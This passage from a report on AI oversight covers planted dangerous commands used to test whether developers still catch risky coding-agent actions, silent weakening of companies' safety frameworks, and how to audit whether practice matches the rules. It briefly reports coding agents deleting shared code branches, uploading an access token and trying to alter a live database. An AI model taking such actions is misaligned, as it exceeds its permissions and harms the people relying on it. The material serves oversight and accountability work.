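Companies might also cite the model to justify asking for approval less often when they really want convenience. Planted tests can check whether asking less often improves protection. Suppose a company plants 100 dangerous commands while its agent asks about everything, and developers catch 20. It then adds a guard that asks only about the actions it judges riskiest, and plants another 100. The guard lets 30 of them run without asking, but developers catch 42 of the other 70, so protection has improved overall. If they had caught only 15 of the 70,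 protection would have worsened. The company has to plant the commands before the guard sees them, because testing only the prompts that reach developers would miss the 30 that the guard let through.

### Warning signs between tests

Planted tests give results only every few weeks, but a company can monitor its logs all the time. Mitchell and colleagues propose several signs that a reviewer may have stopped paying attention, though each sign also has an innocent explanation.

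| Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers have learned the task, or the prompts are clearer |
| Review time does not rise as the agent's actions get more complex | Automated checks now cover the complex parts |
| Reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time | The agent has improved |
| Reviewers do not ask for more information when the stakes rise | The prompt already includes what they need |

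The paper argues for these measures but does not test them, and the last one is its own new proposal. Still, they are easy to collect, and a company can use them to decide when to run an extra batch of planted tests. For example, the typical review time might fall from 12 seconds to 4 over six months while developers keep approving 97% of prompts. If they still catch 80% of planted tests, they have probably just become faster, but if they catch 50%, they are probably skimming.

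Reid and colleagues recommend tracking similar figures, including approvals per hour and the age of the oldest request in the queue, and setting a maximum workload for each reviewer in advance. When requests exceed that limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or bring in more reviewers. The limit belongs in the baseline because a busy team will be tempted to raise it a little at a time.

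### Trust, and learning to spot the tests

Some reviewers will resent planted tests, with some justification. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend the tests, acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also warn that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it (Goodhart's law). A developer whose bonus depends on the catch rate may reject anything that looks slightly odd.

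Results from airports are fairly encouraging. According to Becker and colleagues, earlier research found that threat detection improved at airports that adopted projected images compared with those that had not, and that screeners said the images made the job more engaging. Finding a fake bomb breaks up a long, dull shift of looking at harmless suitcases. Developers may feel differently, because reviewing prompts interrupts their main work.

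A company can reduce the damage to trust by telling reviewers that it plants tests, though not when, and by explaining how it uses the results. It can also report results by team, which loses little information because an individual's results mean almost nothing for the first year. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or more training. These responses address overwork and lack of practice, which are often the reasons for a miss.

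Reviewers should learn immediately when they have missed a test. Becker and colleagues found that people who received this feedback detected more targets overall. But feedback on every decision could backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that people who were told after each trial whether they were right became even more inclined to say that nothing was there, probably because they kept hearing that there had been no target. Reviewers should therefore get feedback only on the planted tests.

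The other common objection is that reviewers will learn to recognise the tests, and will catch fake dangers but miss real ones. Some airport officers in a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues did say they could tell when an image was artificial. But how realistic the images looked depended heavily on where the system put the threat. Officers found fault with 65% of images where the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it was inside a bag.

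A command to delete the customer database would look absurd if a coding agent issued it while changing the colour of a button, but more convincing if the agent were cleaning up old data. A company can also base tests on its own past incidents. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token, or tried to alter a live database. These incidents happened during real work, so tests based on them are less likely to stand out.

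Varying the tests can also train reviewers to notice more kinds of dangerous actions. Becker and colleagues found that people mostly got better at spotting the kind of target they had seen planted, so a company that tests only for deleted files may end up with reviewers who are good at noticing deletions but not leaked passwords.

To check whether reviewers have learned to recognize its tests, the company can occasionally introduce a new kind that is about as difficult as the old ones. If reviewers catch 90% of the familiar kind and 60% of the new kind, the 60% is a better guide to how often they would catch a real dangerous action.

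## Comparing successive versions of a company's safety framework

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other developers have since published their own, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Most of the promises in these documents are conditional. A company might promise to test whether each new model can help someone build a biological weapon. If a model can, the company promises not to release it until it has filters that block such requests and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model. These rules restrict the company itself, and its own executives and board oversee them and can rewrite them.

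Frameworks have to change as models do. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its framework, language models were mostly chat programs, but they now browse the web and write and run code. A revision alone is therefore not evidence of erosion. An investigator has to find out how the revision changed each promise and whether the company told readers about the changes.

### How to compare two versions

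*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) developed a procedure for comparing versions of a safety framework and applied it to the frameworks of all twelve developers. The first step is to collect every version. Some are easy to miss because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only corrected minor details such as typing errors or links, but by late March 2025 Meta had changed version 1.1 of its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones. Anyone tracking a framework should therefore save a dated copy and its hash, and check the file again even if the version number stays the same.

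The second step is to split each version into commitments. A sentence counts as a commitment if the company promises to do something, whether the wording is as strong as "we must" or as weak as "we may". Descriptions of risks and reports of past tests do not count. The earlier versions that Zhu traced had between 17 and 73 commitments each, few enough for one person to check by hand.

The investigator then takes each commitment in the old version and looks for the passage on the same subject in the new one, even if the company has moved it. Next, the investigator checks the new version for commitments that the old one lacked. Each commitment gets one of six codes. For example, a commitment in the old version might read, "We will test every model for dangerous biological knowledge every three months."

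| Code | What the new version might contain |
|---|---|
| Retained | The same duty in different words |
| Strengthened | Tests every two months |
| Weakened | Tests every six months |
| Removed | Nothing about these tests |
| Relocated | Nothing, but the promise survives in a separate document |
| Added | A new promise to test for hacking skills as well |

Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold or trigger, who has to act, how firmly the company binds itself, what it will publish, or what follows from a result. Firmness has four levels. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice ("we test every model") are at the top, followed by "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Changing "we will test" to "we aim to test" therefore weakens the commitment, much like changing "shall" to "should" in CISA's list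 of settings. If a change strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it as mixed.

The last step is to check each material change against the company's own account of the revision, which may be a changelog, an announcement, or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion). A change is announced if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the subject but not the direction or substance of the change, and silent if the account does not mention the subject. Zhu's examples include one of each.

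| Company | Old commitment | New commitment | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Do not release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Announced: the changelog describes the switch |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Partly announced: "Adjusting the update cadence" |
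| OpenAI | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | Work with outside testers if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it | Silent |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, because a reader would still have to compare the two texts to learn what changed. The lenient rate counts only changes that the account does not mention at all.

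Anthropic's revision of its safety framework from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026 was the largest in the study. Zhu found 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce the other 27.

Strict rate = (27 + 31) / 86 ≈ 0.67

Lenient rate = 27 / 86 ≈ 0.31

Anthropic left only 9 of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 of its safety framework materially unchanged. It weakened, removed or relocated 56, strengthened 4, and added 26 new ones. Its account of the revision omitted some changes even though it ran to more than 14,000 words. For example, it did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

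Anthropic announced only part of a change to when it must fully reassess a model. Version 2.2 required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of how much computing power and better methods have gone into a model, or after six months of other improvements. The announcement gave the new schedule, a risk report every three to six months, but did not mention that the fourfold trigger was gone.

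### Results for twelve revisions

Seven of the twelve developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version of their safety frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve of their revisions. Eight of those revisions came with some account of the changes.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
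| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
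| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu found 88 material changes in these revisions but calculated no rate for xAI, because there was nothing to check the changes against. A company can therefore stay out of the average by not explaining its changes. If all of xAI's changes counted as silent, the overall rates would rise to 71% and 43%.

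Across the twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, counting removals and relocations. If the 173 new commitments are included, a third of which are in Meta's 2026 revision, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. The 75% figure is the better guide to what happened to the original commitments, because a new commitment to publish a report does not replace an old one to stop training.

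Companies also seem to have described weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, while mentioning both about equally often. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. The gap on the strict reading appears in seven of the eight revisions, but some revisions had very few strengthenings to compare (four in Anthropic's version 3.0 and two in OpenAI's version 2).

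One explanation Zhu considers is that people who write a changelog describe the broad themes they had in mind and overlook individual promises, which would fit Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. But that would not explain why changelogs describe weakenings more vaguely. Zhu thinks this difference fits older research on organisations that advertise their formal commitments and say less about loosening them. It may also be innocent, since the writers may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

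Longer accounts did not clearly help readers. Zhu found a somewhat stronger link between the number of separate items in an account and a low silent rate. But eight revisions are too few to rule out chance, and the link nearly disappears when the number of items is divided by the number of changes.

Redlines disclosed changes more fully than changelogs and notices did. Zhu checked one redline, for Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, and it marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, the accompanying changelog and website notice failed to disclose two of them. But a redline does not show which edits matter. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic edited a footnote so that the security standard for that level no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published a redline and described the change openly on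 its policy page, but called it minor. A reader who saw only the short footnote edit could easily have missed that it excluded a whole class of attacker.

### How far to trust the rates

A model from Anthropic's Claude family first coded the 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Later, Zhu ran the model three more times and re-examined 249 commitments on which at least one run disagreed with the existing codes.

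This re-examination and a final review barely changed the strict rate, which went from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate fell because the company's account vaguely mentioned many of the changes that Zhu had first called silent. This didn't affect the strict rate, which treats silent and vaguely mentioned changes alike. The strict rate is the safer figure to quote because the lenient rate moved so much under review.

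The strict rate depends more on where coders draw the line between announced and partly announced changes, and they disagreed about that too. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two models' agreement with Zhu on whether changes were announced was 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. But their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, near Zhu's 58%, so the disagreements do not overturn the main result.

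Zhu wrote the coding rules and coded the changes with a hypothesis about the result, and no other person coded them independently. The models that coded them all came from Anthropic, whose own policy was among those coded. There is no obvious sign that the models favoured it, and Zhu has published the texts and every code, so others can redo the work.

The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a company replaces "we will test every three months and publish the results" with "we will test every six months", and announces only the new schedule. One coder might count a single weakened commitment that the company partly announced, while another might count two changes, the announced change of schedule and the unannounced removal of the promise to publish. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to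 20%.

A rate also gives every material change the same weight, so Microsoft's less frequent discussions count as much as Meta's decision to permit some releases it had previously ruled out. An investigator should therefore use the rate to judge how well a company explains its revisions, and read the individual changes to judge how much protection was lost. Even then, the investigator learns only what the company promised, and its practice may be better or worse.

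### Lost numbers and clauses about competitors

Later versions often dropped the numbers that made thresholds checkable. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework defined a level at which a model "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, where the model "has been used" this way and progress is accelerating "from historical rates".

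The "2x" was an example, and under Zhu's own rules dropping an example is not by itself a material change. But DeepMind also removed the dates, so readers no longer know which years to compare with. It also removed the word "can", so the threshold now seems to apply only after somebody has used the model to speed up research.

DeepMind may have had good reasons, since there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress. Anthropic handled a similar problem differently. Version 3.0 of its policy set a threshold at which AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean that researchers had become twice as productive, so in version 3.1 Anthropic specified that AI capabilities overall must improve twice as fast. This made clear which definition applies, though it ruled out the reading that would probably have triggered the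 threshold sooner, because researchers could become twice as productive without doubling overall progress.

Anthropic wrote that its changes in version 3.1 did not significantly alter the policy's substance, while Zhu counted four weakenings and one addition. Both judgements can be reasonable, because a change can matter to one commitment and still be small for the policy as a whole.

xAI's revisions left readers with the least to go on. In August 2025 the company weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In June 2026 it dropped a numerical limit on dishonesty. Until then, xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. That was a generous limit, but an outsider could run the test and check. The replacement refers to "systemic risk acceptance criteria" without giving that number. A reader would have to compare the two documents to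 discover either change.

Other revisions tied a company's safeguards to what its competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

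OpenAI listed this clause in its changelog, so it does not add to the silent rate. The conditions are sensible, especially the duty to tell the public. But the clause lets OpenAI measure its safeguards against a competitor's instead of its own earlier standard. If several companies promise only to stay ahead of the least careful one, and that company keeps getting worse, all of them can lower their safeguards without breaking their own rules. DeepMind's version 3.0 also lets DeepMind consider comparisons with competitors in its decisions about deployment.

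The same OpenAI revision added a footnote that the changelog did not mention. Under this footnote, models that OpenAI makes by compressing or further training a model below the company's "High" threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think their capabilities have increased significantly.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the best-known revision to any framework, Anthropic removed, in stages, its promise to pause. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could not keep up with its own safety requirements. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the safeguards for its third safety level were not ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account.

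Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept a narrower promise. If Anthropic could not yet secure a model to the required standard, it would pause training of any equally or more capable model. The introduction still described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

Version 3.0 removed both the narrower promise and that description. Anthropic now commits to delay development only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. Other demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry. Comparing version 3.0 only with version 2.2 would miss the 2024 change, so an investigator should also compare each new version with the first.

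Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the new version. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

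Anthropic also argued in the policy that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a further problem with the old rules. Reaching a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, which gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached one.

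Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy was never unconditional. Version 1.0 let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and version 2.0 extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the revision, makes this argument but acknowledges that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment.

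Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first but became more positive. They think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own rules. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added two kinds of public document. Risk Reports assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic grades itself on. Both rely largely on the company's own reporting.

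Anthropic's reasons deserve some weight, but it had foreseen part of the problem. According to its announcement, it already expected in 2023 that the later requirements would be difficult or impossible to meet alone, and it hoped governments would be ready to help by then. The new information in 2026 was mainly that governments were not ready.

Anthropic's 2026 removal of the pause does not fit the definition of erosion very well, because the company made the decision openly and defended it at length. It does not fully qualify as adaptation either, because the announcement did not estimate how much the change would increase the risk. The unannounced change in 2024 looks more like erosion.

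### Changes since August 2026

Some of the latest changes in safety policy have appeared outside the frameworks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI announced stricter rules for monitoring models during training and testing. It also promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this planned change as a rewrite.

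In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, its highest level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at that level for the first time and still cited the 2025 framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. "Expect" is weaker than "will" on Zhu's scale, so OpenAI missed an expectation and did not break a firm promise. Comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed this, because the text had not changed.

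Comparing OpenAI's next framework only with the 2025 one could also hide a retreat from the August announcement. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involves tools, for models above a certain capability. If the next framework required monitoring for only half of those training runs, it would look like a new protection compared with the 2025 text, even though it would weaken the August commitment. The baseline should therefore include dated promises that a company makes in blog posts and other documents.

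Anthropic's policy is also spread across several documents. After version 3.0, Anthropic published four more versions by July 8, 2026, each with a redline showing the changes. The contents page of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section on policy changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The framework's changelog describes four versions, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers cannot check the descriptions against them.

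The Roadmap has a better archive because Anthropic moves a goal's old wording to a public page when it completes or substantially changes the goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal to build an internal system for finding ways around the company's safeguards, with the original deadline of January 1, 2027 and a note that the company finished in October 2026. Readers can compare this result with the original promise. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the Roadmap also includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

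On November 30, nine months after removing its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was narrower than the old promise, which also covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted to slow it down.

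The pause shows that a company may hold back models even after dropping a promise to do so. But a written promise would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic paused when it should have, and whether it resumed too soon.

### Scorecards and policy trackers

Comparing versions can make a company that promises a lot look worse than one that promises little, because the first has more commitments to weaken. Scoring each framework as a whole helps correct this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

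As the researchers acknowledge, these scores are low partly because AI companies have had little time to develop their risk management. But a company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so most could do much better by copying what others already do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, a company can accept more risk over time without changing the wording of its framework.

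Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and warned that outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation without a changelog. Their scores apply to the 2025 texts. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34%, so anyone who cites a score should name the version scored.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, with 33 indicators in six areas. Its breadth makes it less useful for detecting whether a framework has been weakened, since a company could offset dropped commitments with better results in other areas.

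An investigator can learn of changes early from the AI Policy Watchtower, a tracker run by the nonprofit Midas Project. It logs edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies did not announce. It does not calculate how much of a revision went unexplained, so the investigator still needs to compare the new version in full with the old one.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

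California and the European Union both have rules on revising frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification." Stelling and colleagues write that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

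Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their safety framework at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Each update must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework has changed.

Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both sets of rules without identifying every promise it weakened. It can justify a revision in general terms, and its changelog can be as vague as Microsoft's "adjusting the update cadence". On the strict reading, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect, compared with 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

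Zhu therefore proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment and state its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. For Microsoft's revision, one entry could read: "Discussion of improvements: every six months, now at least every twelve. Weaker." This is hardly longer than the line Microsoft published. Zhu thinks a redline would also satisfy the proposed duty. Requiring both would be better, because readers of the redline that Zhu checked could not learn the direction of two of its five changes from anything Anthropic had published.

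The AI Office receives every updated framework from the companies that signed the Code, so it could compare the versions itself instead of relying on the companies' lists. It could then calculate a silent revision rate for each company.

A duty to list every weakening could also encourage companies to make vaguer promises, since a company that says only that it "may consider" a pause has little left to weaken. The threat of fines for breaking specific promises creates the same incentive. The duty would therefore work best alongside minimum requirements for what a framework must contain, which the EU's Code already sets for its signatories.

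## Auditing whether practice still matches the rules

A company's staff can stop following its safety framework even if the text never changes. Comparing versions of the framework would not detect this, so an auditor has to compare the rules with what people actually did. The auditor uses the baseline, the register of exceptions, the override logs and the results of planted tests, but also checks whether each is accurate.

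### From choosing the rule to reporting the result

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's developers still follow its rule on permission prompts for coding agents. The auditor should judge each decision by the version of the rule in force at the time, since it would be unfair to hold developers to any other. But the company may have relaxed the rule, so the auditor should also compare each decision with the baseline version and report the two results separately.

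Next, the auditor has to draw a random sample from a complete list of cases, because a team that picks its own examples will pick tidy ones. It also helps to look at cases that seem risky, such as exceptions on their fourth renewal or overrides from the night before a release. The auditor should count these separately, since including them in the random sample would probably make the overall fault rate look worse than it is.

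For each case, the auditor starts with the actual state of the system and works back to the approval. If the prompt is off on a machine, the auditor finds out who switched it off and when, whether an approval covers that machine on that date, and whether the person who signed it had the authority to do so. The auditor should also check that compensating controls are really in place. A form stating that the payroll server is disconnected from the internet doesn't prove that it is, so the auditor should go to the server and try to reach an outside address.

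A second auditor then repeats some of the checks without seeing the first one's results. Interviews work best after this, when the auditors know what to ask. People are likely to answer yes to "Do you follow the rule?", but if asked "What did you do the last time the agent asked you forty times in an hour?", they will describe what they did, and an auditor can compare that with the rule. The auditors should choose whom to interview, keep managers out of the room, and include people who have recently left the team.

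The audit report should go to someone the overseers do not control. For example, a head of security who grants exceptions to the rules should not decide what happens to an audit of those exceptions. Audit reports usually go to a board committee, but this is awkward for a safety framework because the board may have approved the decisions being audited. The report should also list anything the auditors asked to see and did not get.

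### What 59 clean records prove

Suppose the auditor checks 59 randomly chosen records and finds nothing wrong. If 5% of all the records were faulty, the chance of drawing 59 sound ones in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the records are faulty. This is the same calculation as for the shuttle's 24 safe flights. The result is nearly the same whether the company has 2,000 records or 200,000.

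An auditor who expects an occasional fault can plan a larger sample that allows for one.

| Share of faulty records to rule out | Records needed if none is faulty | Records needed if one is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor has to choose the column before starting. Checking 59 records, finding one fault, and then checking another 34 to reach 93 gives the company two chances to pass. If 5% of its records are faulty, this raises its chance of passing from about 5% to about 7.5%.

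Even if an audit correctly finds a fault rate just under 5%, a lot of harm is still possible, because nearly 500 of 10,000 approvals could be bad. The rate also counts a missing date the same as an agent with unapproved access to a live database. The auditor should therefore define serious faults in advance and count them separately.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every fault in the sample. An auditor who notices only half of them can conclude from 59 clean records only that fewer than 10% are faulty. Having a second person repeat some checks helps to estimate how many faults were missed. Suppose two auditors examine the same 200 records. The first finds 12 faults, and the second finds 10, including 8 of the first auditor's 12. This suggests that the second auditor finds about two-thirds of all faults, so the total is probably about 15. Together they found 14, so they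 probably missed about one.

Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. In an audit, it works only if the two auditors tend to miss different faults. If both accept the same unconvincing excuse, the estimate will be too low. Anthropic's testers added little protection for a similar reason, since they missed the same commands as its classifier.

### Cases that never enter the sample

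A sample can't reveal faults in cases that are missing from the list it is drawn from. In the earlier example of a company with 400 machines, 60 had the permission prompt switched off, 42 of them without approval. An auditor who checked all 22 entries in the company's register could find every signature in place and report a fault rate of zero, even though 70% of the exceptions in use had no approval.

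Auditors can solve this problem by sampling machines instead of records. About one machine in ten has an unapproved exception, so a random sample of 59 machines would contain about six with exceptions. The chance that it would contain none is less than 1 in 1,000.

Financial auditors test accounts in two directions. To check that recorded transactions are real, they pick entries in the accounts and look for the invoice or delivery note behind each one. To check that the accounts are complete, they pick delivery notes and look for the matching entries. Checking for erosion depends more on the second kind of test, because a team that has stopped asking for permission produces no permission records to sample.

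Some safety decisions leave no physical trace for an auditor to start from. If a company informally decides that a new model is too similar to the last one to need testing, the auditor won't find a wrong setting on any machine. The auditor then needs a list from another source. For example, they could use computing bills to list all models trained above a certain size, then check whether each one has a test report.

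### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four ways it had fallen short. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the text required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic methods for eliciting a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. And in one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy.

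Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Missing the deadline by three days is the easiest to understand and probably the least important. The missing elicitation methods matter more, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full capabilities can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought this probably hadn't happened, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

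Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush. It changed the rule openly and gave a sensible reason, as adaptation requires. But staff had missed the deadline by three days, and the change gave them three more months. An auditor who later used only the new text would find a five-month gap compliant. Anthropic also carried out the review itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether there were shortfalls beyond the four.

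The best-known accusation against OpenAI came from an outside group, the Midas Project, the nonprofit that runs the AI Policy Watchtower. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework, and therefore California law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model itself acting against its developers' intentions, and said OpenAI had not put them in place. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it did not believe this one could do. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

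The published text doesn't settle this dispute, but an auditor with internal records could get further by checking when OpenAI adopted its reading. If staff wrote it down before anyone knew how the model would score, they were interpreting an unclear rule. If they arrived at it only after the model had reached "High" and the release was approaching, they were in effect making an exception without recording it as one.

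Anthropic has since given people outside its management some power to order checks. Version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's board, request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. The trustees must also approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly. This power is useful, but it covers the Risk Reports and not the day-to-day exceptions that might have undermined them.

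### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators' job would include checking whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices. By October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

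METR published its first results on November 5. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, one of the dangers for which the company's policy sets a threshold.

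Because METR's evaluators had access to the confidential version of Anthropic's Risk Report, they had a much better chance than public readers of seeing how close the speed-up from AI might be to a factor of 2. The public version, in August, put the speed-up below 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. From numbers in the confidential version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

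However, those readers still cannot check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it described which important evidence it had to leave out.

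In late November, a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 that the company could not share the unredacted report even with the committee (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

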